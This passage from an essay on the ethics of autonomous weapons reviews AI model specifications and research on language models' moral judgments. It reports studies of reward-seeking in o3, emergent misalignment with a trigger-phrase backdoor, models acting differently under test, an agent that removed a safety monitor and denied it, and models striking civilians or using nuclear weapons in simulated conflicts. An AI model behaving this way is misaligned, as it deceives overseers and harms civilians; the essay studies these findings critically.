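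OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) is more specific about violence than the two Anthropic rules. It lists "red lines", under which nobody may use the company's models to facilitate war crimes, genocide, torture or terrorism, or to create biological or nuclear weapons. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the old and new versions and found the red lines unchanged. In one example from the 2025 version, a user asks how to build a remotely detonated bomb and the model declines to give instructions. Under that version, the model should also do nothing when two of its highest-ranking rules conflict, as Arkin's governor does when a prohibition conflicts with an obligation.

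Bombing men who have surrendered is a war crime, so the red line covers Sparrow's case if the model recognises the bombing as one. The red line does not help with the rocket launcher, because a ban on war crimes does not define how many expected deaths are excessive.

OpenAI and Anthropic want their models to understand reasons for somewhat different purposes. Mowshowitz observes that OpenAI's principles are still rules of action, while Anthropic stresses character. OpenAI explained in its March 2026 article that benefiting humanity is the company's own goal, not one it wants its models to pursue autonomously. It wants them to follow a chain of command running from OpenAI through developers to users, even when some people would disagree with the result. The new Spec, in a passage Mowshowitz quotes, warns against both a model that follows instructions only literally and one that "privately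 decides what someone 'really' wants". So OpenAI asks its models to understand reasons mainly to serve people's intentions better. A soldier of that type, whom Walzer would recognise, would carry out his orders intelligently, refuse criminal ones, and leave the merits of the war to others.

Unlike the ethical governor, a model trained by either approach could learn why surrender matters. It might then recognize that a tank crew who have climbed out and sat down on the road are surrendering, even if nobody listed that posture in advance. But the model might explain the reasons well without caring about them, like the anthropologist who studied a violent cult.

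### Right answers, unintended lessons

Neither company says its training fully works. Anthropic warns that Claude's behaviour may not always reflect the constitution, and OpenAI lists several ways in which its models depart from the Spec. One that bears directly on weapons is that a model can give the right outputs in training "for unintended reasons" and then behave in unintended ways in situations that differ from those in training.

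Suppose that in every training case the surrendering soldiers have their hands up. A machine could learn to spare people who have given up fighting, or to spare people with raised hands, and it would score perfectly in training either way. The two rules give different answers when a soldier walks out of a trench carrying a wounded friend and cannot raise his hands, but by then training is over and no one is grading the machine's decisions.

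A cleverer machine could learn a third lesson, which is to do whatever the grader rewards. Højmark and colleagues tested for this in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), a study by OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that examines AI models for deception and similar behaviour. A model that aims to help its users usually acts like one that aims for a high score, because developers try to reward helpfulness. To distinguish the two, the researchers took versions of OpenAI's model o3 from successive stages of a single run of reinforcement learning, and taught each version that its grader favoured one thing while its users or developers wanted another. Versions from later in the run more often did what they had been taught the grader favoured.

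The run included no safety training, so the result does not show that the models OpenAI sells behave this way. But it suggests that reinforcement learning can by itself push a model towards pleasing its grader, which matters because the same process is supposed to instil good values. An autonomous weapon with this tendency would spare prisoners only as long as it predicted that sparing them would score well. It would resemble the version of Sparrow's aircraft that spares the soldiers only because live prisoners are useful for an exchange.

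Training can also teach a model far more than its designers intended. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley, Tan and colleagues further trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which a user asked for help with code and the answer contained an undisclosed security flaw. Nothing in the examples concerned violence or politics. On eight unrelated questions that the researchers had selected, the retrained model gave answers they judged to be misaligned about 20% of the time, while the original GPT-4o gave none. The retrained model said that AI should enslave humans, offered dangerous advice and praised Nazi leaders.

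Models trained on secure code did not change in this way, so the extra training alone was not the cause. Models trained on the same insecure code did not change either when the user in the training examples had asked for it for a computer security class. The change seems to have come from the apparent betrayal of the user. One plausible explanation is that the model had already learned, from its earlier training text, what sort of character would secretly sabotage someone's software, and that training on the insecure code made it behave more like that character in general.

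The questions were chosen to bring out the effect, and even so, about four in five answers were acceptable. But a fault that appeared in a fifth of one kind of case would be intolerable in a weapon. The researchers also trained a version that misbehaved only when the prompt contained a particular trigger phrase, so ordinary tests could have missed the fault. Some models also behave differently when they detect a test.

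Working systems also go wrong. The week before its new Model Spec appeared, OpenAI disclosed that one of its agents, a model that carries out tasks on its own, had removed a safety monitor and then denied doing so (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*).

All these failures look strikingly human. People also try to please their examiners and hide what they have done, and the tyrants the retrained model admired were human. Nothing in this evidence resembles the highly intelligent bee whose morals Sidgwick and Darwin argued about.

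A defender of the argument from alien morality could fairly answer that the reward-seeking model has no morality, since it would pursue any goal that its grader favoured. That fits the third premise, under which every AI would have a different core morality or none. But the later versions of o3 differed from the earlier ones because of how much of one kind of training they had received, which suggests that the fault comes from the training method and need not occur in every AI. The more likely danger is a machine whose values match ours in the cases that its trainers thought of but differ in cases like that of the man carrying his friend, and war produces a great many such cases.

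### Soldiers learn imperfectly too

Upbringing and military training leave the same kind of gap in people. In the US Army study from Iraq that Arkin cites, 28% of soldiers and 31% of marines said they had faced ethical situations they did not know how to respond to, although troops reported receiving ethics training. Recruits also learn proper conduct for reasons their instructors did not intend. One may treat prisoners properly because he respects them and another because his sergeant is watching, and the instructors might not notice the difference until the sergeant is killed.

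The fact that training cannot guarantee a machine's values does not by itself make the machine unfit to decide, since the same standard would disqualify most armies. The comparison with soldiers does less to show that any particular machine is fit. A recruit arrives with eighteen years of upbringing and, on Street's account, evolved tendencies that he shares with his instructors and most of his enemies. When his training does not cover a situation, he relies on these, and other people can roughly guess what he will do. A language model relies on whatever it has learned from a vast quantity of text, and its behaviour can be harder to predict, as the study of insecure code showed when its results surprised even the researchers who ran it.

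Military training must also overcome a recruit's reluctance to kill while teaching him whom he may not kill. Most soldiers learn both and do not become more willing to kill in civilian life. Whether a model could do the same is an open question. Further training that taught a polite assistant to select people for attack might also make it behave badly in unrelated tasks. But training on insecure code did no such damage when the user had a legitimate reason to want the code, so a model that learned about killing only from cases with a clear lawful purpose might keep the rest of its values. Nobody should rely on this until someone has tested it with training examples that involve killing.

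### Whose values

To train a machine to hold human values, somebody has to choose which values. Mor, Abend and colleagues, in *Professor Yuval Shany discusses Claude's new constitution in latest article*, describe Claude's constitution as an attempt to instil the values that Anthropic wants Claude to follow. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) lists several Claude models among its authors, so the values of earlier models have had some part in shaping later ones. At OpenAI, any employee can propose changes to the Model Spec, and the company also collects comments from the public. Kembery, Lambert and colleagues (2026), in *Emerging International Best Practices for AI Model Specs*, found that developers around the world now publish such documents, with little independent guidance on how to write them.

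The people who compare answers also influence the model. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) trained an early OpenAI model in this way using about 40 contractors, mostly English speakers in the United States and South-East Asia. They acknowledged that this group did not represent everyone the model would affect. None of the contractors was there to represent people who might one day be attacked.

Moral views about who should die vary between cultures. For *The Moral Machine Experiment*, Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2018) collected about 40 million decisions from online volunteers in 233 countries and territories, who chose whom a self-driving car should spare when it could not avoid killing someone. Almost everywhere, people tended to spare humans over animals and more lives over fewer. But the preference for sparing the young over the old was much weaker in a group of countries that included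 Japan, Indonesia and Saudi Arabia than in Europe or Latin America. The volunteers were not a representative sample of any country, so the comparison is rough.

Howard welcomes such differences. He thinks we should value moral diversity among robots as we do among people, because we learn from one another's disagreements. A health-care robot in Saudi Arabia might rightly differ from one in Europe in its habits about viewing unveiled bodies. For weapons he relies on agreement instead, since Saudi Arabia and the United States have both ratified the main principles of the Geneva Conventions. Formosa and Ryan similarly point to a broad, though not universal, consensus on the rules of war.

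Training a machine to hold human values works well for the rules that people share. Trainers in any country could agree to teach a machine that it may not bomb soldiers who have surrendered. Training works less well for proportionality, on which experts disagree widely. The American experts in Statman's study accepted more civilian deaths than the foreign experts did, so a machine that learned from the Americans would probably kill more civilians to destroy the same headquarters. Both groups of trainers could truthfully say that they had taught the law of war.

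Diversity among weapons would not have the benefits that Howard sees in diversity among people, either. Two officers who disagree about a strike can argue, and one may persuade the other. But if one country's drone strikes an apartment building, it does not help the family inside that another country's drone would have waited an hour.

Arkin's governor at least records this choice in a table that a lawyer can read and object to. In a trained model, the same choice is spread across many thousands of comparisons made by raters who may never have known they were helping to set a limit on civilian deaths.

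## How current AI models judge questions of killing

If an AI had a different core morality from ours, or none, its judgments about killing should differ from people's. Since 2023, researchers have been asking language models who should die, first in traffic accidents and later in simulated wars, though they can't test every possible AI.

Most of these researchers compare a model's answers with average human opinion, which shows whether its values are typical. Fewer compare them with defensible criteria, such as the laws of war. The two comparisons can give different results. For example, volunteers in the Moral Machine experiment leaned towards saving athletes rather than obese people, while most of the first language models tested the same way leaned slightly in the other direction. It is hard to call that disagreement with average opinion a moral failing.

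### Runaway cars and trolleys

Takemoto (2023), in *The Moral Machine Experiment on Large Language Models*, gave the Moral Machine test to GPT-3.5, GPT-4, PaLM 2 and Llama 2. In one dilemma, a self-driving car whose brakes have failed can carry on and kill three elderly people crossing against a red light, or swerve into a barrier and kill the man, woman and boy inside. Takemoto generated 50,000 such dilemmas, but GPT-4 answered only 10,000 because of the cost.

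Like people, most of the models preferred to save humans over pets and larger groups over smaller ones, but their preferences were often stronger. People slightly favour saving women over men, and every model except Llama 2 favoured women more strongly. These models therefore departed further than people do from the principle that a person's sex should make no difference. PaLM 2 was the only model that preferred to save the smaller group, though only slightly. When Takemoto asked it why, it often gave the false answer that fewer people would die.

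Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, found a flaw in this experiment. In Takemoto's data, saving the larger group appeared as "Case 1" about three times as often as saving the smaller group. A model biased towards answering "Case 1" would therefore seem to favour saving more people. Oh and Demberg balanced the data and gave several models 16 versions of each dilemma that differed only in format. Some versions swapped the order of the options, for instance, and others replaced "Case 1" and "Case 2" with "(A)" and "(B)". The most consistent model in this part of the study, the largest Llama 3.1 they tested, gave the same answer to all 16 versions of only 12.61% of the dilemmas.

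They conclude that the models cannot reason morally about dilemmas. This seems too strong, because the models were much less consistent on some dilemmas than on others. When the two groups differed only in sex, changing the format reversed the Llama model's answer 70% of the time on average, compared with 22% when they differed only in number and 16% when the choice was between humans and pets. Someone who thought sex irrelevant but had to choose anyway would also answer arbitrarily. The reversals about numbers are harder to excuse. The models did much better when one option killed nobody.

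The language of the test and the researcher's instructions also affect the models' answers. *Decoding Multilingual Moral Preferences* (2024) ran the test in several languages and found that the models' biases varied by language. It also found that GPT-3.5 preferred to save fewer characters, the opposite of Takemoto's result. The researchers suspected that the instructions caused the difference, since Takemoto had asked which outcome was "better for autonomous driving" and they had not.

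Researchers have tested newer models on the simpler trolley case, in which someone can pull a lever to divert a runaway trolley from five workers to one. All five models in *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (2026), including Claude Sonnet 4.6, called pulling the lever permissible, as most people do. *How Utilitarian Are OpenAI's Models Really?* (2026) tested four OpenAI models with several wordings of the question. GPT-4o seldom endorsed pulling the lever when the user asked "Should I…?", because it refused to give advice. All four models tended to endorse it when asked whether it was morally permissible. They agreed less about the footbridge case, in which the only way to save the five is to push a man off a bridge. Models that reason at length before answering approved the push more often, though they still often rejected it or refused to answer.

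A model can also agree with people about which acts are worse but disagree about how bad they are. Ohio State University's *Study Shows ChatGPT Cannot Reliably Mirror Human Moral Judgment* (2026) reports on a study that compared two OpenAI models, the newer of them GPT-4o, with 940 people who rated 60 situations, most of which had nothing to do with killing. The models' ratings correlated highly with people's but differed clearly from them in 52 of the 60 situations. Such a difference could change how many civilian deaths a model would accept in an air strike.

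None of these dilemmas tests a model's judgment about whom it is permissible to target. A model that always saved the larger number of people might still bomb the surrendering soldiers in Sparrow's example if it calculated that terror would shorten the war.

### A preference for doing nothing

*Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2025) compared GPT-4-turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Llama 3.1 with 285 Americans on 13 moral dilemmas, such as whether to allow medically assisted suicide. *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* (Dolan, 2025) explains that the models were more likely than people to recommend doing nothing, even when acting would help more people. The models also tended to answer "no", so rewording a question could reverse their advice. Both biases appeared again in a second experiment with 474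 new participants, and in a third that used everyday problems from an internet forum.

The bias towards "no" may have little to do with morality. *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) tested whether models tend to agree with whatever they are asked, as people do in surveys, and found that they leaned towards "no" whether it meant agreement or disagreement. The bias towards inaction seems to come at least partly from chatbot training, since Cheung and colleagues found it in the chatbot version of Llama 3.1 but not in the version trained only to predict text.

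Lee, Song and colleagues (2026), in *OMIT the Action*, built a larger test from 218 pairs of questions. In one pair, a driver has badly injured a deer, and a friend knows how to kill it humanely. In the first version, the friend is waiting for instructions, and the question is whether to ask the friend to go ahead. In the second, the friend is about to kill the deer, and the question is whether to stop the friend. Consistent answers would be yes and then no to end the deer's suffering, or no and then yes to prevent the killing. Answering no to both leaves the deer alive in the first version and dead in the second, so Lee and colleagues count this as a bias towards inaction.

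The eight models in the main test answered no to both questions at rates ranging from 6% for Gemini 2.0 Flash to 55% for a small Gemma model. In each of three model families, the larger model had a lower rate than the smaller one. Five additional models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4.3, ranged from 6% to 25%. These figures overstate how common the bias is, because Lee and colleagues selected dilemmas on which AI models playing philosophers of different schools disagreed. The eight main models averaged 30% on the selected dilemmas and 17% on a random sample from the full set. A low rate doesn't always mean that a model is consistent, because answering yes to both questions is just as inconsistent, and Gemini 2.0 Flash did that 23% of the time.

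The order in which a model reasoned also affected the bias. Asking it to state a moral principle before answering reduced the bias on average, while asking it for a tentative answer and then for the best argument on the other side increased it.

Declining both to ask for a killing and to prevent it is not always a mistake. In the deer case, someone might think the decision belongs to the friend. But that reason does not justify allowing an air strike that would kill too many civilians. Suppose a model declines to order a strike on the rocket launcher beside the apartment building, on the grounds that the expected deaths would be excessive. If it also declines to cancel the same strike when someone else has scheduled it, the residents die, even though the law requires an excessive attack to be called off. A bias towards inaction therefore protects civilians only when holding fire is the default,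 as it is in Arkin's ethical governor.

### What a life is worth

*Utility Engineering*, by Mazeika and colleagues (2025), tries to measure how much models value different outcomes. The researchers repeatedly ask a model which of two outcomes it prefers, then calculate the values, or utilities, that best fit its choices. They find the choices coherent enough to count as a value system, and argue that the models do more than parrot biases in their training data.

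The utilities can be converted into exchange rates between lives. In the best-known result, GPT-4o would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life. This differs from the usual human bias towards one's own country. The laws of war support neither bias, so an attacker who weighed civilian deaths by nationality would be applying the wrong criteria.

There are reasons to be careful with such a figure. A model that must choose between two outcomes cannot answer that the lives are equally valuable, so a trivial habit may look like a preference. The calculation can also magnify a small preference. To see how, suppose that the value of saving *N* people from a country is

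*b* + *a* ln *N*,

where *b* measures how much the model favours that country and *a* measures how much it cares about numbers. If *b* is higher for Japan than for the United States by a difference *d*, one Japanese life is worth e^(*d*/*a*) American lives. With invented values of *d* = 0.5 and *a* = 1, the rate is about 1.6. If the model cares less about numbers, so that *a* = 0.2, the same slight favouritism gives a rate of about 12. A shocking exchange rate may therefore mean that a model is strongly prejudiced, or that it is slightly prejudiced and pays too little attention to how many people die. Both would be serious faults in a weapon, but they are different faults.

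It is also unclear how models can have a coherent value system when Oh and Demberg reversed some of their answers by changing labels. Both findings could be true, since an average over many questions can be stable even when the individual answers are not, but a weapon acts on individual answers.

Xu, Zhu and Yan tested nine models in 50,400 trials of dilemmas about people with different protected attributes, which are characteristics covered by discrimination law, such as race or sex. All nine showed biases, but their preferences varied by model and situation. Models that anyone can download showed stronger preferences for marginalised groups. This is evidence that AI models don't share a single ranking of human lives, although it doesn't make any model's ranking acceptable.

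### Choosing targets

*Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025) judged models' choices by the law rather than by opinion. In each simulation, one model played the governments of six imaginary countries during a 14-turn air conflict. Each government chose up to three actions per turn from a list of 30, ranging from diplomatic messages to air strikes. The list included five strikes on military targets, five on targets with both military and civilian uses, such as bridges and power stations, and five on civilian targets: a hospital, a refugee camp, a religious gathering, a residential city and a commercial airport. GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 and Llama 3.1 each completed 30 simulations.

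| Model | Simulations with at least one civilian strike | Average civilian strikes | Average dual-use strikes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | about two-thirds | 3.47 | 17.43 |
| GPT-4o | about one-third | 1.50 | 16.83 |
| Gemini 2.5 | about one-sixth | 0.90 | 14.77 |

Six governments choosing three actions in each of 14 turns make 252 choices. Random choices would include about 42 strikes on civilian targets, so all three models avoided civilian targets much more than chance would predict. They seem to have some grasp of distinction. But distinction forbids even one deliberate attack on civilians, however many other civilian targets an army spares.

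The strikes also became more harmful as the conflict went on. Drinkall gave each kind of civilian or dual-use target an estimated death toll based on real attacks, from 5 for a bridge to 221 for a residential city. The average estimated toll of such strikes rose from 16.5 in the first four turns to 27.7 in the last five. The estimates are rough, but the trend suggests that a model's early decisions in a crisis may be a poor guide to its later ones.

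Drinkall set the same conflict in the South China Sea, Eastern Europe or the Middle East. The region made no detectable difference to how often the models struck civilian targets, although some models attacked more dual-use targets in certain regions. GPT-4o may value lives in some countries far above lives in others, but its attacks on civilians in this experiment did not show that. However, with only ten simulations per model in each region, the experiment could have missed a moderate effect.

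Half of the actions on the list were strikes, which Drinkall acknowledges may have encouraged aggression. The models were playing governments, some of which wanted to overturn the existing order, so a strike on a hospital might reflect a model's prediction of what such a government would do rather than its judgment of what is permissible. No human players took part, so we don't know whether people would have attacked fewer civilians in the same game.

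In a 2025 study that Drinkall describes, Mavi and colleagues instead gave models unlawful orders to see whether they would refuse. This tests compliance with the law more directly, but only when the order is obviously illegal. A model that refuses every order to bomb a hospital could still accept far too many deaths in an attack on a railway station.

### Simulated nuclear crises

*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026), a study from King's College London, tested more recent models. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two rival nuclear powers in 21 games. On every turn, each model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, announced an intention, and then chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. The options ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war.

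In 95% of the games, at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for battlefields rather than cities. Claude used them in 86% of its games, Gemini in 79% and GPT-5.2 in 64%. All-out nuclear war was rare. Gemini chose it once and Claude never did. GPT-5.2 reached it twice, but only because the simulation sometimes replaced a player's choice with a more extreme one to represent accidents. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, even when losing.

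GPT-5.2 behaved differently under time pressure. In games without a deadline, it used tactical nuclear weapons 17% of the time and lost all four of its games against other models. When the scenario set a deadline, it used them in every game and won six out of eight. Someone who tested it only without deadlines might have concluded that it was too restrained to be dangerous.

The models also differed on targeting civilians. Before one of its nuclear strikes, GPT-5.2 wrote that it would hit only military targets and avoid population centres, while Gemini threatened a full nuclear launch against the other side's population centres. That threat is appalling, but governments also threatened each other's cities throughout the Cold War.

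Payne thinks the models lack the taboo against any use of nuclear weapons that has held since 1945. They seemed to draw the line at all-out war, whereas most human strategists would draw it at first use. This may be because models do not feel the fear that restrained Kennedy and Khrushchev in 1962. Payne also considers whether the human taboo is weaker than it looks, and has survived only because no crisis has yet put it under enough pressure.

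The rules of the game may explain some of the escalation. The side that took the more escalatory action generally gained territory, and a large enough lead won the game. The instructions also described one of the leaders as unpredictable and willing to take high risks. Payne responds to the worry about priming by pointing out that every model played both sides, and that the models behaved very differently when given the same roles. This is good evidence that the differences between the models are real, but it doesn't rule out that the setting made all of them more aggressive.

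Comparing the models with real leaders is also unfair to the models, because the leaders risked losing actual cities. Drinkall mentions Emery's hypothesis that abstract, computer-assisted war games tend to end in escalation, including nuclear use, because they hide the moral consequences. A better comparison would put people and models in the same game. Payne cites one such study, by Lamparth and colleagues (2024), in which earlier models were significantly more aggressive than national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China. The models were also very sensitive to how the researchers framed the scenario.

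### From answers to conduct

GPT-4o appears in many of these studies, and its answers are hard to reconcile with a single morality. It refused to advise a user facing the trolley problem but called pulling the lever permissible when the question was impersonal. When playing the government of an imaginary country, it sometimes bombed civilians. Llama 3.1's choices also varied. It preferred inaction in everyday dilemmas but struck civilian targets in most of its simulated wars. The role a user assigns to a model seems to affect its choices at least as much as any general disposition to kill or to spare.

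The models generally prefer to save more lives, value people above animals, and attack civilians less often than chance would predict. These results give little support to the idea that AI models have an alien core morality. Their mistakes are mostly familiar ones: threatening cities or giving too much weight to a person's nationality. The models also differ so much that a claim about the morality of AI in general would be hard to defend. In the same conflict, Llama 3.1 attacked civilians almost four times as often as Gemini 2.5.

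The evidence better fits the other half of the third premise, that a machine would have no core morality. A model whose verdict depends on whether the options are called "Case 1" or "(A)" does not seem to hold firm values. But the larger models were usually more consistent than the smaller ones, and wording also swayed the academics in Statman's study of proportionality. The models were less consistent than people in most of these comparisons, but the difference is one of degree.

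All of this evidence consists of text. In Payne's games, even a model's own announcements did not reliably predict its next choice. Claude's low-level actions matched its announcements 84% of the time, but 70% of its mid-range actions were more aggressive than it had announced. These results show how much a stated intention can differ from a decision, though they do not show that Claude deceives people elsewhere, because bluffing was part of the game.

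A model that chooses "civilian hospital" from a list in a test might be more careful if it believed that the hospital was real, just as many people who have shot a prisoner in a video game would never hurt a real one. It might also be less careful if it controlled a weapon through a long series of technical steps that never used the word "hospital". Researchers state the morally important facts in a dilemma, such as that the men have surrendered or that ten people are at home, whereas a weapon would have to detect these facts. Armies face a similar problem when they survey soldiers about ethics, but they can compare the answers with years of records of how soldiers have behaved in combat.

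## Whether the right decision must be made for the right reasons

Suppose engineers built a machine whose verdicts always matched those of a good human judge. It would spare Sparrow's surrendering soldiers, and also the man who cannot raise his hands because he is carrying a wounded friend. Purves and colleagues would still object to it, though anyone who cares only about verdicts should be satisfied. In their argument about codifiability, they denied that such a machine was possible, but their second objection applies even if it is.

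### The sociopath and the racist

In outline, the second objection is:

1. Whoever decides to kill someone in war should do so for the right reasons.
2. When an autonomous weapon attacks, the machine decides whom to kill.
3. A machine cannot act for reasons.

Therefore there is something wrong with using an autonomous weapon to kill people, even if it picks the right people.

A right reason is a fact that justifies the killing, for example that a gun crew is shelling a town. To show that reasons matter, Purves and colleagues imagine two soldiers whose country is defending itself against an invasion. One is a sociopath. He takes no pleasure in hurting people, but he never sees the harm an act would do as a reason against it. The other is a racist who has long wanted to murder members of the ethnic group that most of the invaders belong to, so he eagerly goes to war. He obeys the rules on distinction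 and proportionality, but he kills every victim out of hatred. Most people would be uneasy about an army that knowingly sent either man to fight.

Purves and colleagues think an autonomous weapon would be like the sociopath, because it would feel no hatred but moral considerations would not motivate it either. Armies already include some sociopaths, whom recruiters find hard to screen out. Purves and colleagues reply that failing to keep out a few is very different from having a policy of sending large numbers of them to war.

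They consider two accounts of what it takes to act for a reason. On one, an agent's beliefs and desires must produce the act; on the other, the agent must regard some fact as counting in favour of it. They think an AI has none of these attitudes, and point out that Sparrow assumed the opposite in his 2007 article. His example of an aircraft that bombs people out of revenge depends on that assumption, because an aircraft without desires could not act from revenge.

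Purves and colleagues describe their conclusion as a pro tanto reason against using these weapons, which could be outweighed if the machines behaved significantly better than human soldiers, for instance by making fewer mistakes. They give the example of an ordinary landmine, which kills whoever steps on it, and a more advanced one that might recognise soldiers and let children pass. Only the advanced mine chooses whom to kill, and it does so without the right reasons, so the objection applies only to it. Purves and colleagues accept this odd result, but add that a mine able to spare civilians would be a moral improvement in that respect. Few people would choose the ordinary mine, which suggests that the objection carries little weight when many innocent lives are at stake.

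They also hope their argument does not count against driverless cars. A car rarely has to choose whom to kill, whereas an autonomous weapon exists to do so. But a car that does have to choose also lacks the right reasons, so the objection should apply to its choice too.

### Semler on agency without consciousness

Two of the three philosophers later relied more heavily on consciousness. According to an abstract on PhilPeople, Talbot, Jenkins and Purves argue in their chapter *When Robots Should Do the Wrong Thing* (2017) that robots without consciousness probably lack the mental capacities needed for agency. Moral limits on how to bring about good results apply only to moral agents, so these robots should produce the best results, even if people should not. On this view, a robot in the rocket launcher example should strike at once, because fewer people would die in total, even if a human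 officer ought to wait. A machine that always matched a good human judge would therefore sometimes be wrong.

Semler (2025), in *Moral Agency without Consciousness*, argues that a moral agent need not be conscious. She imagines philosophers helping engineers build a robot that is a moral agent, without making it conscious. By consciousness she means the felt side of experience, such as the way pain hurts. The robot could still store information and reason with it. Semler examines four capacities it would need to be a moral agent.

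On the standard account, an action is intentional if beliefs, desires and intentions cause it in the right way. Semler argues that none of these states has to feel like anything. A woman who packs her passport for a trip to Zurich believes that Switzerland is a country, but she has no particular experience of believing it. Desires are harder, because wanting something often does have a feel, but Semler follows the common view that a state is a desire because of how it combines with beliefs to produce action.

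The robot must be able to apply concepts such as wrongness and pain in sophisticated ways, and to distinguish moral rules from conventions. Semler argues that it could have the concept of pain without having felt any, because we use a third-person concept of pain when other people are hurt. The robot could know that people in pain want it to stop, that causing pain is bad, and how pain affects what people do.

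Semler also answers Rodogno, who compares a judge without moral emotions to a blind woman with a device that identifies colours. He thinks the woman could not grasp how colours are connected with moods, and so would not fully understand what "red" means. Semler thinks this sets the standard too high. The woman could learn that blue calms people, and even why, and it would be odd to say that she had no concept of red.

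**Responsiveness to moral reasons.** The robot must notice morally relevant facts, treat them as reasons, and be ready to decide differently if the facts change. For example, it would notice that soldiers had surrendered and count this against attacking them, but would attack if they were still fighting. The philosopher Carissa Véliz objects that a moral agent must "feel the pull" of reasons. Semler answers that people often make moral decisions without this feeling, and sometimes against their feelings. A soldier who longs for revenge but spares an enemy because he has surrendered is responding to a moral reason.

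Someone could follow a moral rulebook perfectly without understanding it. Semler borrows a list of the abilities that understanding involves from Alison Hills. Hills thinks a person who understands why something is wrong can follow an explanation of it, explain it in her own words, and reach the right conclusion in a similar case. A machine that understood why soldiers who surrender should live might work out that it should also spare the crew of a crippled warship who are struggling to keep it afloat. Semler sees no reason why any of these abilities should require feelings.

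Elisa Aaltola disagrees. Psychopaths can be good at working out what other people feel without sharing those feelings, which suggests to her that moral agency requires shared feeling. Semler replies that psychopaths may understand morality but not be motivated by it, or that their problems may come from poor self-control. Purves and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that the evidence also fits the first explanation. If that explanation is right, their sociopathic soldier does understand the moral reasons he ignores.

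Véliz objects more modestly that a moral agent need not have felt every kind of pain, but must have some sense of what pleasure and pain are. Semler points out that someone who has never been a refugee can understand why being one matters morally. We also know that it is wrong to make an octopus suffer, although we cannot imagine what its suffering is like. But everyone in her examples is conscious. The examples show that people can understand a harm they haven't experienced, which doesn't prove that a machine could understand harm without experiencing anything at all. Semler admits this, and says her claim is partly speculative because there is no being that has moral understanding but lacks consciousness. She argues instead that her opponents must explain why knowing that pain is bad is not enough.

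Some critics would say that an agent without feelings could not be motivated to act morally. Semler answers that it could still want others to fare well. It might have fewer selfish desires than we do, since satisfying them would give it no pleasure. MacIntosh held that a full moral agent must care, and it is unclear whether wanting something without any feeling counts as caring.

Semler also answers the charge that she has watered down the idea of moral agency. She argues that her robot would meet the usual definition, including moral responsibility, but concedes that this will not convince people who think responsibility depends on emotion.

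If Semler is right, a lack of consciousness would not stop a machine from acting for reasons, so Purves and colleagues need another argument that no machine could. She adds that if the problem is codifiability, it is a problem with how people program machines. But she does not claim that present AI systems are moral agents, and says that simple chatbots are not. Some of the language models in the earlier experiments would fail her test of responsiveness to reasons, at least in those dilemmas. A model that changes its answer about who should die because the options are labelled "(A)" and "(B)" is responding to something that isn't a moral reason.

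### Erskine's synthetic moral agents

We blame states for wars of aggression and expect companies to keep their promises. The political theorist Toni Erskine calls such organisations institutional moral agents, because they can deliberate, reflect on their reasons and act on the result. States cannot feel pain or guilt, so she concludes that moral agency does not require these feelings. She calls a possible machine with the same capacities to deliberate, reflect and act a synthetic moral agent.

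Semler notes the obvious reply that organisations are made up of conscious people. When a cabinet decides to invade a neighbour, the ministers know what it is like to be hurt, even if the state does not. The comparison therefore leaves open whether a system with no consciousness anywhere in it could be a moral agent.

Erskine thinks a machine would need what she calls reflexive autonomy to be a moral agent. It would have to evaluate and revise the instructions people gave it, and act on reasons of its own. The Phalanx gun system on warships can find, track and shoot down incoming missiles by itself, but she considers it autonomous only in a very weak sense. She thinks no existing machine is a moral agent.

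Erskine also does not assume that a synthetic moral agent would behave well. Human soldiers hold back partly because they sympathise with the enemy, care what other people think of them, and hope for mercy if they are captured. A machine that could not suffer and had no place in human society might have none of these motives. Such a machine could act for reasons, but they might be the wrong ones, so the objection would still apply in a slightly different form.

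People are also poor judges of what goes on inside a machine. Erskine retells the story of a mine-clearing robot, built like a stick insect, that lost a leg each time it blew up a mine. The colonel in charge stopped the test when the robot was dragging itself along on its last leg, because he thought the test was inhumane. The robot was fairly simple and could not suffer.

### Whether the victim has a complaint

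Even if no machine can act for reasons, that inability may not wrong anyone. The laws of war contain many rules about whom soldiers may attack and how, but few about their motives. One explanation is that intentions are hard to discern, which Purves and colleagues mention when discussing the decision to go to war.

In 1991, the philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson imagined a pilot asking whether it would be permissible to bomb a munitions factory near a children's hospital. She thought it would be very strange to answer that it depends on the pilot's intentions. The pilot needs to think about the factory and the hospital, and examining their own intentions will not help.

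One of the racist's victims was a gunner who was shelling a town without justification. On McMahan's view he was liable to attack, so killing him did not wrong him. Suppose that if the racist had not shot him, a comrade with no hatred would have done so a second later. The gunner's family would have good reason to despise the racist, but it is hard to say how the racist's motive made the gunner worse off.

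Our unease about the racist may also come from a fear that he will murder someone when nobody is watching. Purves and colleagues stipulate that he follows the rules, but it is difficult to set that fear aside completely. If this explains our unease, we are worried about what he would decide in other circumstances. That worry would not apply to a machine that always decided correctly, but it would apply to one that spared prisoners only to please its grader.

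Purves and colleagues could reply that some of the unease remains even when we are sure nobody will break the rules. For example, we care about a police officer's intentions even when she carries out official duties. They also imagine a state whose policy is to deploy racist soldiers. This policy would be repugnant even if the soldiers killed only lawful targets, because the state would be endorsing their hatred.

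This reply works for hatred, but a machine has no hatred for a state to endorse. Acting for a bad reason may be objectionable in a way that acting for no reason is not. *Should autonomous weapons need a reason to kill* (2022) uses this difference to argue, against Purves and colleagues, that the machine is morally preferable. Ordinary soldiers are likely to act for the right reasons but might act for the wrong ones, which a machine that cannot act for reasons cannot do. The article concludes that a preference for human troops based only on their reasons would be justified only if the troops were ideal.

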